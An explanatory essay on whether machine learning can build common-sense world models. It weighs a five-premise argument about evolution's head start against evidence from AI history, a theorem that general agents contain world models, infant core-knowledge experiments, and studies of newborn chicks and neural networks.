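# Can machine learning build the common-sense world models that evolution produced?

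## The argument and the terms it uses

Researchers in artificial intelligence use "common sense" to mean everyday knowledge of how objects, causes, places and agents behave, in a form that still works in new situations. Much of it is anticipation, which requires a world model, an internal model of what is likely to happen next given the present situation and any action. People and many other animals have world models good enough to live by. Researchers disagree about whether machine learning can produce one as good. One long-running argument that it cannot, or cannot without help, starts from the premise that animals begin life with something that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to accumulate, while present learning systems begin without it.

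A cup pushed to the edge of a table falls if its centre of mass lies beyond the edge, so a few millimetres can determine whether it falls. Infants a few months old already have expectations about scenes like this. They look longer when a precariously perched box fails to fall. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes this finding from developmental psychology as a starting point. By that age, infants have had months of looking and touching in addition to whatever wiring they had at birth, and looking times alone cannot separate the effects of the two.

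A video world model, a program that generates the next seconds of a scene from a first frame, starts with a grid of coloured dots. As a rule its designers have put in nothing about cups, edges or gravity, and whatever it has on those subjects came out of the videos in its training. Luo and colleagues gave eleven such models pairs of almost identical frames, one on each side of a tipping point, and counted a pair as solved only if the model got both futures right. Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 did best, with 18.3%, where coin-flipping would score 25%. (A model that ignores the difference and always lets the object fall scores zero, which is how a polished generator can end up below chance.)

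A chess program is even less prepared for the cup. Before its first game, its designers gave it a board, a list of legal moves and a definition of winning, but nobody has supplied the equivalents for the cup. First of all, it lacks the state, meaning the facts about a situation that determine what happens next, as distinct from how the situation looks. In chess the program is given the state, but the state of the cup is a small distance that someone or something has to extract from the picture.

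### Five premises and a conclusion

The argument has no single canonical text. Its parts turn up across seventy years of writing on learning machines, and put together they run like this:

1. Acting well in unfamiliar situations takes a world model that deals in objects, causes and agents.
2. Evolution gave animals much of that model, or a head start on acquiring it.
3. Current learning systems start without it, from pixels or from tokens (words and fragments of words).
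4. Training a system to predict such inputs does not reliably produce the model.
5. Trial and error cannot find the model in feasible time.

Therefore current learning methods will not build it unaided.

The main argument for the first premise is that a world model can be reused when the goal changes. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) explains that a system that has learned only which actions earned a reward has to learn again for each new goal. A system that has learned how its surroundings respond to actions can apply the same knowledge to the new goal. The model has to be accurate only about the things that determine which action works, and a model that meets this standard is an actionable world model. *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, in The New Atlantis, illustrates why the standard is hard to meet. A coffee mug has endlessly many properties, but when a draught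 comes through the window, the only one that matters is that the mug will hold down paper.

The usual reason given for the second premise, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, is that learning takes time and can be dangerous. If a feature of the world has stayed constant throughout a species' history and survival depends on knowing it, natural selection should favour animals that do not have to learn it. How much knowledge a genome can carry is a separate question.

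The computer scientist Yann LeCun is a well-known defender of the fourth premise, at least for predicting raw pixels. The fifth premise depends mostly on the words "in feasible time", because evolution was itself a search by trial and error, and it succeeded. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes mutation and natural selection as a primitive form of reinforcement learning. A defender of the fifth premise can therefore claim only that trial and error takes more trials than any engineer could run, not that it never succeeds.

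### How a learning system learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. If every unit in the network connects to every other, *N* units have *N* thresholds and *N*² connection strengths, so a thousand units have about a million parameters (Zador 2019, *A critique of pure learning*). Training usually begins with random values. The network produces an output for an example, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the output is, and an algorithm works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss. It makes those changes and moves on to the next example, many millions of times. The resulting knowledge is stored in the parameters, without anyone writing it down.

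Training methods differ in where the measure of error comes from. In supervised learning, people provide it by labelling the data, for instance by attaching the word "giraffe" to a photograph. In self-supervised prediction, which needs no labels, the training program hides part of the data, such as the next word of a sentence or the next frame of a film, and the loss is the gap between the network's guess and the hidden part. Language models get most of their training this way. The supply of examples is enormous because almost any recorded data can be used.

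In reinforcement learning, the machine form of trial-and-error learning, the data come from acting. An agent in some state takes an action, the state changes, and a number arrives, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so as to make the expected value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

as large as possible, where $r_t$ is the reward at step *t* and the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, usually makes later rewards count for less. The reward grades what the agent did and is silent about what it should have done. To find something better the agent must explore, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. The set of everything it might have to try is the search space. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, points out in Edge's *A Separate Kind of Intelligence* that this space grows with the very flexibility one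 wants: the more things a system could do, the harder it is to search through them.

Reading the third premise correctly requires distinguishing an input from a representation. An input is the data a system receives, and a representation is the internal form in which the system encodes that data, such as a list of objects with positions. The child and the computer receive nearly the same input. Gopnik (2017) describes a stream of photons and air vibrations that reaches the child directly and reaches the computer as pixels and sound samples. The argument claims that the child's brain is already disposed to turn that stream into things and events. A network may learn to do the same through training, so a system that receives pixels need not represent the world as pixels. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, cite a case from Atari video games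 in which a program first learned a compact encoding of the screen and then learned to play from it as well as a program that received hand-coded states. Atari screens are simple, so the example proves little about kitchens, but it does show that the fourth premise doesn't follow from the third and needs its own evidence.

To a network, words are at first tokens with no link to the things they stand for. According to *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026), human language grows out of world models that people already have, while AI developers often start with knowledge derived from language and build the rest on it.

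The remaining term, inductive bias (also called a prior), means whatever makes a learner prefer some explanations to others before it has seen any data. Zador illustrates it with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which most people continue with 10. A learner free to fit any polynomial of degree four has five adjustable numbers and only four data points, so it can fit the sequence perfectly and continue with 42 or any other number. Given the same data, a learner restricted to straight lines must continue with 10. By the "no free lunch" theorem, every learning method does badly on some possible body of data, so no learner can be entirely without bias. Current networks therefore do have inductive biases, and the third premise must be narrower than it first appears. If the premise is right, these networks lack biases about objects, causes and agents in particular.

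### From the child machine to Moravec

Alan Turing introduced to computing the idea of dividing a mind into what it starts with and what it learns. Turing (1950) wanted a computer that could pass for a person in written conversation, and guessed that the program would need about a billion binary digits. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people might finish it in fifty years. As a quicker route, he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped the child's mind would be like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets."

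Someone would have to find the right child machine, and Turing compared this search to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution, because a person who can trace the cause of a weakness can choose a change likely to fix it.

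Turing also argued that rewards can teach only a little. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. He imagined a child who has to discover the text of a poem by guessing and receives a blow for every wrong guess. Identifying each letter takes up to five yes-or-no questions, so a poem of a thousand letters would take up to five thousand, and many of the answers would be blows. He concluded that the machine would need other channels of communication, such as a language for receiving orders.

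He was more hopeful about learning, which he described as a search for a form of behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. He recommended trying possibilities at random because he thought there were probably very many satisfactory ones. The fifth premise in effect contradicts this belief. If good world models are rare among all the things a network could become, trying possibilities at random helps very little.

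John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, challenged the notebook comparison and argued for a child machine with a good deal built in. In *The Well-Designed Child*, McCarthy (1997) proposed that evolution had designed children to interpret what they sense in terms of objects that persist when out of sight, and suggested designing robots the same way. In a talk ten years later under the same title, McCarthy (2007) said that people had been proposing blank-slate baby machines since 1950, and bet that such a machine would need a long time just to infer that three-dimensional objects exist. He knew of no system that had done it. His bet is an early and fairly modest version of the whole argument, because he said the process would be long, not impossible.

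The best-known statement of the evolutionary side comes from the robotics researcher Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that computers reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests comparatively easily but can hardly be given the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. His explanation was that perception and movement have evolved for far longer than abstract thought. He wrote, in a passage that Zador quotes, that the sensory and motor parts of the human brain encode "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world". He thought abstract thought was perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old and seemed difficult only because people are still bad at it.

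The observation, now known as Moravec's paradox, has held up only in part. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, and ignore the many that are easy or hard for both, so the apparent pattern may only reflect which tasks they chose. He adds that recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of a skill that would be hard for machines until deep learning made it routine from about 2012. He also doubts the explanation, because reasoning about open-ended situations may depend on the old sensorimotor knowledge.

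Some of the contrast remains. When Quanta Magazine (2026) asked the researchers behind two leading humanoid robots, Boston Dynamics' Atlas and Agility's Digit, whether their machines could manage any staircase or doorway, one answered "Not reliably" and the other did not think the problem was totally solved. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* presents a test of 544 elementary questions for models that already excel at complex mathematics and coding, though it also reports significant progress on them within six months. Narayanan is probably right that the paradox cannot predict which skill machines will master next, but the five premises need only the narrower claim that animals inherit knowledge of the world that learning systems fail to recover.

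### A strong and a weak conclusion

"Will not build it unaided" can mean two things. On the strong reading, current methods cannot produce an actionable world model however much data and computing power they get. On the weak reading, they can, but they need either far more experience than an animal does or help, such as built-in structure. Erik Larson, whose 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* is reviewed in The New Atlantis, comes close to the strong reading. He argues that machine learning detects regularities, that common sense requires leaps to explanations no regularity contains, and that only a fundamental breakthrough would join the two. Dupoux and colleagues are nearer the weak reading. They think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away, but the remedy they propose is a learning procedure, in which an outer loop modelled on evolution tunes a learner's starting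 state and an inner loop lets it learn from experience.

As worded, the premises support only the weak conclusion. A method that does not reliably produce a world model may still produce one sometimes. The premises also cover prediction and trial and error only separately, and the two might succeed together. Dupoux and colleagues describe how the combination works. A predictive model lets an agent try out actions internally, so it can plan instead of trying things blindly, and the agent's own actions give it data that it would miss by only watching. The strong conclusion requires an argument of principle that also covers this combination.

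One clean success would refute the strong conclusion, but no number of failures can establish it, because the next system may do better. It is hard to agree, though, on what counts as a clean success. Luo and colleagues also tested a vision-language model, which learns from images and text together and answers in words, on the frames that the video generators got wrong. It changed its prediction on 61% of the steps that crossed the tipping point and on only 15% of equal-sized steps that did not. In *FlowBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat the pooled accuracy of human participants in every category of spatial question about real scenes, such as which of two objects is closer to a third, but people did better than all the untuned models on simulated scenes. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. Results like these seem to count against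 "cannot". A defender of the strong conclusion can reply that such models had help, because they learned from text that people wrote, which is already full of common sense. That reply is fair, but a defender who makes it gives up the strong conclusion for the weak one unless they can also show that the help was indispensable.

Evidence against the weak conclusion would have to concern how much data a learner needs. Zador compares children with a system for answering questions about pictures, which was trained on more than ten million labelled examples. To match that in a year, a child would have to ask a question roughly every three seconds, day and night. The comparison covers only labelled data. A child takes in far more unlabelled experience, and Zador grants that no known theoretical limit rules out an algorithm that could exploit it. If a network of generic design acquired a one-year-old's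 expectations about falling cups from a year of what a one-year-old sees and does, that would count heavily against the weak conclusion. So would finding that newborn animals lack such knowledge and pick it up within days by some general-purpose method, because the brain would then be a learner that manages without the head start.

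## What a world model must contain to guide action

Before anyone can test the first premise, that acting well in unfamiliar situations takes a world model, they have to settle what counts as one. Researchers apply the term to video generators, learned simulators and several other kinds of program, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026). Work on planning uses a narrower definition, in which a world model is an estimate of the transition function

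$$P(s' \mid s, a),$$

the probability that the next state will be $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, accept any estimate that gets each of these probabilities right to within a stated error. The $a$ in the formula is what makes the model useful for choosing. It is less helpful to know what usually happens to cups near edges than to know what happens if one pushes them.

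### Planning with a small model

Suppose a cup can be at the edge of a table, in the middle of it, in a robot's hand, or broken on the floor. The robot can push the cup, lift it or put it down. The probabilities below are invented.

| Where the cup is | What the robot does | Where the cup goes |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | Push | Middle 0.7, floor 0.3 |
| Edge | Lift | Hand 0.9, floor 0.1 |
| Middle | Push | Edge 1 |
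| Middle | Lift | Hand 1 |
| Hand | Put down | Middle 1 |

Every other combination leaves the cup where it is. The table is a complete transition function, and planning with it takes only multiplication and comparison. If the cup is at the edge and the goal is to have it in the middle, pushing works with probability 0.7. Lifting the cup and then putting it down works with probability 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the robot should lift. If the goal changes to having the cup in hand, lifting works with probability 0.9 and pushing before lifting works with probability 0.7, so it should still lift first. The robot gets this answer from the same table without further learning. Real planners face far more states, and some systems, such as the Dreamer agents, practise inside a learned model instead of calculating, but they also use the model to work out which actions to take.

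In this example, the model only has to put the chance of a successful push on the right side of 0.9 to be actionable. The true chance is 0.7. If the model estimated 0.5, it would be wrong by 0.2 and the robot would still lift. An estimate of 0.95 would be only slightly less accurate, but the robot would push and break three cups in ten.

### Appearances, states and rewards

A real robot would receive an observation of the cup, such as a camera image, rather than its state. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) therefore includes a second function in its formal description, $O(o \mid s)$, the probability of observation $o$ in state $s$. The same state can produce many images, for instance when somebody switches on a lamp. Two different states can also produce nearly the same image, as when a cup sits a millimetre to either side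 of its tipping point.

A model can therefore predict appearances, meaning the next image, or it can track the state, meaning what is the case and how that will change. Oh illustrates tracking with a photograph of a diver in mid-air. Viewers infer that there is a pool below the frame, expect a splash, and know what would happen if the pool were empty. The pool is part of the state although no pixel shows it. A video generator may draw convincing pictures while getting hidden facts wrong, as the generators in the flip test did with the tipping point, and a model that tracks the state well may still draw poor pictures. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* treats tracking as the primary ability for physical tasks and predicting appearances as a way to test and refine it.

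A model can also leave out some differences between states. Suppose the robot's only reward is for clearing the table. A cup in the hand and a cup on the floor are both off the table, so a model trained for this reward can merge the two into one state. In the merged model, lifting clears the table with certainty and pushing clears it with probability 0.3. Both figures are correct, and the model is smaller and quicker to learn than the full one. Then the owner asks for the cup in the middle of the table. The merged model still contains the 0.7 for pushing, but it has lost the 0.9 for lifting, which was the probability that the cup ends up in the hand rather than on the floor. The robot cannot compare the two plans until it has lifted more cups and learned how often it drops them.

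### Brooks's objection

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that robots could act competently without such models. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, rejected dividing a robot's control system into units that pass descriptions of the world to one another. He built robots from parallel parts, each of which connected perception directly to action and produced its own activity. These robots moved around ordinary offices without supervision. In a retrospective on the paper, Jordanous (2020) describes the parts as layers of reactive behaviour and says that Brooks took the evolution of human intelligence as his guide. Evolution suggested to Brooks that he should start with creatures that react, but Moravec drew the opposite conclusion from it, that animals carry a vast store of encoded experience.

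Brooks is remembered for the idea that the world is its own best model. If a robot can look again at any moment, a stored description is at best a copy of what it could see anyway, and it may be out of date. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019) gives a supporting example, the task of keeping a pole upright on a cart by moving the cart back and forth. Near the upright position, the pole's motion follows linear equations defined by one set of coefficients. An engineer can pick a wrong set at random, work out which corrections would balance a pole with those coefficients, and apply the same corrections to the real one. For a wide range of wrong sets, the real pole stays up because the controller constantly observes it and keeps correcting, even though the engineer's model is useless for prediction and wrong about facts such as the pole's length.

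Looking again helps less when the important fact is out of sight, and it doesn't help when the first mistake can't be undone. If a robot learns that a push was bad only by seeing the cup hit the floor, it is too late to prevent the fall. Brooks's approach is also easiest to defend for a machine with a few fixed goals. It is less clear that layers of reactions could handle a long list of goals that often changes.

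### The theorem of Richens and colleagues

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that beyond a certain level of generality, an agent must have a model. Their theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and an agent that sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. The cup example fails the last condition because a broken cup stays broken, so we will assume for now that somebody puts a new cup at the edge whenever one breaks.

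The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals are ordered sequences of these, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault, and to do well it has to judge which is more likely to succeed. The theorem assumes that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's probability of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable, where $\delta$ is its failure rate. It assumes nothing about how the agent was built or trained.

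The proof uses choices between alternatives to measure probabilities. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a push from the edge succeeds, but can only set goals for the robot and watch what it does. The observer sets a goal that involves ten pushes, with the cup returned to the edge before each one. The robot can meet the goal in two ways. It can start with one agreed action and then get at most $k$ successes (the low bet), or start with a different agreed action and then get more than $k$ successes (the high bet). The robot cannot influence how the pushes turn out, so the best it can do is bet on the likelier result, and its first action shows which bet it made.

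The observer repeats this with larger and larger values of $k$. The high bet is almost certain to win when $k$ is 0 and cannot win when $k$ is 10, so the robot must switch to the low bet somewhere in between. If pushes succeed with probability 0.7, the chance of at most six successes is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so a perfect agent switches at $k = 7$. The observer then divides 7 by 10 to get 0.7. By doing the same for every combination of state, action and next state, the observer can recover the whole transition function without inspecting the robot's internals.

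An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, and a small number of pushes gives only a coarse reading. The theorem limits the resulting error:

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here $P$ is the true probability and $\hat P$ is the observer's estimate. Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, because each push counts as two sub-goals and the opening action adds one. With $P = 0.7$ and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.15. A hundred pushes lower that bound to about 0.05. Even an agent with a high failure rate must encode an accurate model if that rate holds on deep enough goals. The guarantee is weak for rare events. For an outcome that happens once in a thousand tries, a hundred attempts allow an error of about 0.003, which is three times the true probability. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem and still treat a rare disaster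 as impossible.

The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals must all be achieved at the next step. Such an agent needs to know only which action is best, not how likely it is to succeed. A robot that must have a cup in hand one step from now will lift it whether lifting works nine times in ten or four times in ten, because pushing the cup never works. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can narrow down any transition probability from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for such goals. Sequences of sub-goals are different because they require the agent to weigh one probability against another.

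They also tried the method on agents that had learned a randomly generated world of 20 states and 5 actions from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. For the deepest goals, the average error of the recovered model fell from 0.155 with the least training to 0.031 with the most. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But these agents planned with a built-in explicit model, so the experiment tests whether the method can recover a model and cannot show that one appears in an agent built without it.

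### What the theorem leaves open

Brooks's robots are not a counterexample, because the theorem doesn't cover machines with only a few standing aims. The theorem also doesn't require engineers to build or train a model explicitly. If an agent becomes competent through trial and error alone, the model is implicit in its choices. Richens and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of learning a model is no longer a good reason to train agents without one. They add that the proof shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model. The agent may not plan with that model, and the proof supports no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

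The result applies equally to policies that evolved, were learned by the agent or were written by hand. The paper suggests it might also apply to animals. An animal that must get multi-step tasks right at the first attempt, perhaps because failure would kill it, has to meet the competence assumption and so must have a model. That is a reason to expect world models in nature, but it doesn't settle how much of them is present at birth.

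The theorem also does not determine the terms in which the model is written. The mathematician supplies the list of states, and the experiment used 20 states with no objects in them. The theorem therefore supports the first premise's claim that a world model is necessary, but not its claim that the model must represent objects, causes and agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state. The goals still refer to the true state, so an agent can reach one without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer to observations instead, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. In the extreme case, where every state looks the same, there is nothing for it to know. An agent whose goals are all about what appears on its camera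 may therefore need less than a model of the state.

The competence assumption is demanding too. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that any agent without memory that is less than optimal will fail too often on some sufficiently deep goal, however high the permitted failure rate. The paper instead assumes competence only on goals that depend on a particular transition. If the agent does well on those goals, its choices reveal an accurate estimate of that transition, whatever its mistakes elsewhere. The paper's example is an agent that carries out tasks on websites, where success often depends on one step such as logging in. It reports that such agents often succeed even when their model of everything irrelevant is completely wrong. The first premise therefore holds for realistic agents in a weaker form. They need an accurate model of the steps on which their goals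 depend, but not of everything else.

### A model that nobody asked for

If competence requires a model, one might appear in an agent that was never trained to predict anything. Freeman and colleagues, then at Google Brain, tried to produce this effect six years before the theorem. They started from the premise that brains came from competition for survival, not from training on prediction errors. At each step, their agent received a real observation with probability $p$. Otherwise it received the output of a second network, which took as input the agent's last action and the previous observation, real or generated. The agent couldn't tell which kind of observation it was getting. Both networks were trained on reward alone, so the second network improved only when its outputs helped the agent score.

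In the first experiment, the agent had to swing a hanging pole upright on a cart and then balance it. It still succeeded when it saw one frame in ten, and about half the time when it saw one in twenty. The researchers then trained new agents entirely inside the invented world and moved them to the real task. These agents could often swing the pole up and hold it for a while if the second network came from a run with very few real frames. In runs with plentiful real frames, the network learned no usable model because the original agent never needed one. The models also had errors, such as one in which the pole came to rest at a tilt.

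The clearest case of a partial model came from a grid with apples to collect and fires to avoid. A typical network learned to predict what the agent would see after moving down or to the right, but learned no reliable prediction for the other two directions. An agent can collect plenty of apples by moving down and right, so it did not need the other predictions to earn reward. The result is like the merged cup model, except that training produced it. It would be of little help to an agent that had to return to its starting point.

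The experiment shows that pressure to act well can create part of a world model, which counts against the claim that such models must come from training on prediction or from a designer. It is weaker evidence about common sense. In the pole task, the agents received positions, angles and speeds directly, so they did not have to work out the state themselves. In a third task, a car-racing game, the agent could still drive with 70% of the frames missing, but a separate network had already learned to compress the images. Built-in structure also mattered. In the grid task, a network designed to treat every location alike reliably beat one without that bias, despite having only 1,201 parameters compared with 10,650.

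### What common sense adds

All these results concern small, closed worlds. Common sense has to cover kitchens, streets and other people, and nobody can practise every goal that might come up there. Lu and colleagues adopt the hypothesis that a realistic world contains orders of magnitude more long-range goals than any limited agent could explore. An agent must therefore be able to apply what it learns from one cup to jugs, vases and things it has never seen, which it can't do with a table that stores each situation separately.

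An agent needs more knowledge to handle a change in how its surroundings work than to pursue a new goal. Earlier work by Richens and Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned a model of causes. A transition function can record that fallen cups and wet floors occur together without recording which causes the other, and that is enough for planning as long as nothing changes. If someone replaces the open cup with a sealed bottle, only an agent that knows why the floor gets wet can expect it to stay dry when the bottle falls.

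Common sense also includes knowing what to ignore. Some details, such as flickering light or camera noise, can nearly always be ignored. Others matter only for certain goals, such as the weight of a coffee mug when a draught comes in and someone needs a paperweight. Past experience is an unreliable guide to which details will matter, because, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out, the most important events in a physical system may never appear in a fixed set of training data. A model shaped by a single reward discards whatever that reward did not depend on. A person clearing a table also ignores the mug's weight, but can still use that knowledge when the papers start to move.

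## What animals know at birth, and how much a genome can carry

The second premise is that evolution gave animals much of their world model, or at least a head start on learning one. The best evidence would be a newborn that behaves competently before it has had time to learn. But anything evolution passes on must fit into a genome, which holds far less information than a brain.

### Core knowledge

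The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke is the best-known defender of the view that infants are born with knowledge. In *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024), she proposes that they have at least six innate systems of "core knowledge", for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Each works automatically and unconsciously from birth, and concerns things that nobody can perceive directly, such as the solidity of an untouched object. She thinks the systems are ancient, because very different animals behave in similar ways. A rat that has lost its bearings in a rectangular room looks for hidden food by the distances and directions of the walls, and ignores an obvious landmark such as one white wall among black ones. 18-month-old toddlers make the same mistake when they look for a hidden object.

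In *Initial knowledge*, Spelke (1994) lists three principles about objects. An object holds together as it moves (cohesion), it travels along a single connected and unobstructed path (continuity), and it changes another object's motion only by touching it (contact). Solidity follows from continuity, because a ball that passes through a shelf has taken an obstructed path. This is not much knowledge, and Baillargeon, Li and colleagues (2009), who also take core knowledge to be innate, describe it as a shallow causal framework for understanding events.

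Most of the evidence comes from violation-of-expectation tests, which compare how long infants look at a possible and an impossible event. *Origins of knowledge* (Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues, 1992) used this method to test whether four-month-olds expect that one solid object cannot pass through another. The infants repeatedly watched a ball drop behind a screen and then saw it resting on the floor of a small stage. The experimenters next put a shelf above the floor and dropped the ball again. When they raised the screen, the ball was either on the shelf or on the floor beneath it, as if it had fallen through. The infants looked longer when the ball was on the floor, even though it had landed there every time before.

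Young infants also don't know many things that adults find obvious. In an experiment that Spelke describes, Xu and Carey had a toy duck and a child's shoe emerge alternately from opposite sides of a screen, never both at once. When they took the screen away, ten-month-olds were no more surprised to find one object than two. Kim and Spelke (1992), in *Infants' Sensitivity to Effects of Gravity on Visible Object Motion*, showed infants videotapes of a ball rolling up or down a slope. Seven-month-olds looked longer when the ball sped up going uphill or slowed down going downhill, but five-month-olds did not. Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994), in *Early knowledge of object motion*, found that four- and six-month-olds did not expect a hidden object to keep moving smoothly. Infants therefore seem to grasp continuity before gravity and inertia. On this evidence, the knowledge that a cup falls when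 it loses its support is probably not inherited.

Spelke used this order of development to argue for innateness. Infants see evidence of gravity everywhere, but evidence of continuity is harder to find because objects enter and leave their field of view whenever their eyes move. If infants learned both principles from experience, they should learn gravity first. Spelke also argued that a child who watches a support give way can learn that unsupported objects fall only if the child already recognises that the object that fell is the one that lost its support. If children use the same principles to pick out objects and to predict their movements, they cannot have learned those principles by watching objects. Both arguments depend on assumptions about what a learner could extract from raw experience, and when Spelke made them, nobody had a learning system good enough to test those assumptions.

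### What the infant experiments leave open

The experiment on solidity cannot rule out that infants learned from experience that things do not pass through shelves. A four-month-old who is awake for nine or ten hours a day has had more than a thousand hours to learn this. Longer looking also may not mean surprise. Infants sometimes look longer at a display because it is new, and sometimes because it is familiar and they have not yet tired of it. In the shelf experiment the impossible outcome was also the familiar one, so a critic can say that the infants preferred it for that reason. Control groups help with such doubts. In a study of hidden collisions that Spelke cites, one group of infants saw an object go behind a screen and another object start to move on the far side. These infants later looked longer at a fully visible event in which the objects never touched than did infants who had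 not seen the hidden version. A general liking for that event would have shown up in both groups.

In *Predicting the outcomes of physical events*, Hood and colleagues turned the infant experiments on solidity and support into search tasks, and two-year-olds failed to show the knowledge that four-month-olds had apparently shown. Searching makes extra demands on memory and planning, so the failure does not prove that the knowledge is absent. But to know where to reach, a child must also predict where the ball will be, which is harder than noticing that an outcome looks wrong. If the infants' expectations are part of a world model, two-year-olds cannot yet use that model to act, at least in this task.

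Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, object that Spelke treats core knowledge as simply the product of evolution and so leaves out how it develops in an individual. Their objection matters even if all the experiments are sound. Calling knowledge innate specifies roughly when it appears, but doesn't explain how the parts of the brain behind it develop.

Experiments on newborns and on animals raised in the dark exclude months of visual experience. Spelke describes Eleanor Gibson's "visual cliff", a raised platform between a shallow drop and a deep one, with glass over both so that no animal can fall. Rats raised in darkness avoided the deep side the first time they saw it. Cats raised the same way at first walked on both sides, but began to avoid the deep one over the next few days as their sight improved, even though they had always been safe on the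 glass. Human newborns look longer at a group of 4 or 12 objects when it matches the number of syllables they are hearing, but not when the choice is between 4 and 8. These results show early perception of depth and rough number, but they don't show that a newborn expects a hidden object to go on existing.

### Chicks in a world where objects teleport

Newly hatched chicks are better subjects for that question. They can walk on their first day, and they imprint on the first conspicuous moving object they see, meaning they become attached to it and try to stay near it. An experimenter can hatch a chick in the dark and control everything it sees afterwards.

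Wood, Ullman and colleagues, including Spelke, raised eight chicks this way for *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024). For four days, each chick lived with one virtual object that moved around a virtual room and never went behind anything. In the tests that followed, two screens rose from the floor, one on each side of the object, and the object moved behind one of them and stayed there for two minutes. In harder trials, a screen slid across to cover the object and then carried it off to the side, so the chick had to infer the object's position from the screen's movement. In the first minute of searching, all eight chicks spent more time at the correct screen in the easier trials, and seven did so in the harder ones. Each chick completed more than 700 trials, which partly makes up for the small number of chicks.

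In a second experiment, four chicks grew up with an object that always reappeared from behind the screen it had gone behind, and four others with an object that always reappeared from behind the opposite screen, as if it had teleported. Both patterns were perfectly predictable, and each chick saw its own pattern thousands of times. When the experimenters then hid the object and left it hidden, all eight chicks searched where it had disappeared, so the four that had only ever seen the object switch screens had apparently learned nothing from that experience.

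A chick could pass the second experiment by going to the place where it last saw the object, without any expectation about hidden objects. The trials with the moving screen count against this explanation, because the chicks last saw the object in the middle of the room, though they may have been following the screen. Even if the chicks used one of these simpler strategies, they had an inductive bias about objects, because they preferred one regularity to another that was equally easy to predict, before they had evidence for it and despite evidence against it.

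The bias still depends on experience of some kind. Wood and colleagues cite earlier work in which chicks that had seen objects jump about in plain view later did badly on tests with hidden objects. Chicks also need suitable visual input to learn to recognise things. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects*, chicks raised with a single virtual object recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects.

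### Networks that see what the chicks saw

Justin Wood raised 35 chicks, each with a single object that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. The chicks could later tell this object from an unfamiliar one across 11 ranges of viewpoint they had never seen. Wood concluded that powerful machinery for recognising objects is inherent in the newborn brain, a claim he no longer supports. To test the claim, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, built a copy of the chicks' chamber in a video-game engine. They recorded what an agent would see as it moved around inside, and trained neural networks on those images without labels.

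They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier to tell the two objects apart from the network's internal encodings, using 11 ranges of viewpoint for training and the twelfth for testing. Networks trained with five different methods scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, where chance was 50%. Part of this accuracy came from built-in structure. These were convolutional networks, whose wiring treats every part of an image alike, and untrained ones already scored from 60.1% with 10 layers to 76.1% with 34. But a four-layer network improved from 52.5%, close to chance, to 77.2% after learning to give similar encodings to images that followed one another within about a third of a second. Transformers, which are more generic networks without this spatial wiring, also learned the task, but somewhat less well.

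Wood, a co-author of the 2024 study, therefore withdrew the earlier conclusion. The team now argue that the newborn brain contains a general mechanism for learning from the order of events, and that this mechanism is enough. By their rough estimate, even the largest training set, 80,000 images, corresponds to about four hours of seeing, far less than the chicks had. One weakness of the comparison is that the classifier received labelled pictures of both objects, which no chick did. However, most of the networks that learned from the order of images also passed a version of the test without labels, and the networks matched the chicks in which viewpoints were easy and which were hard.

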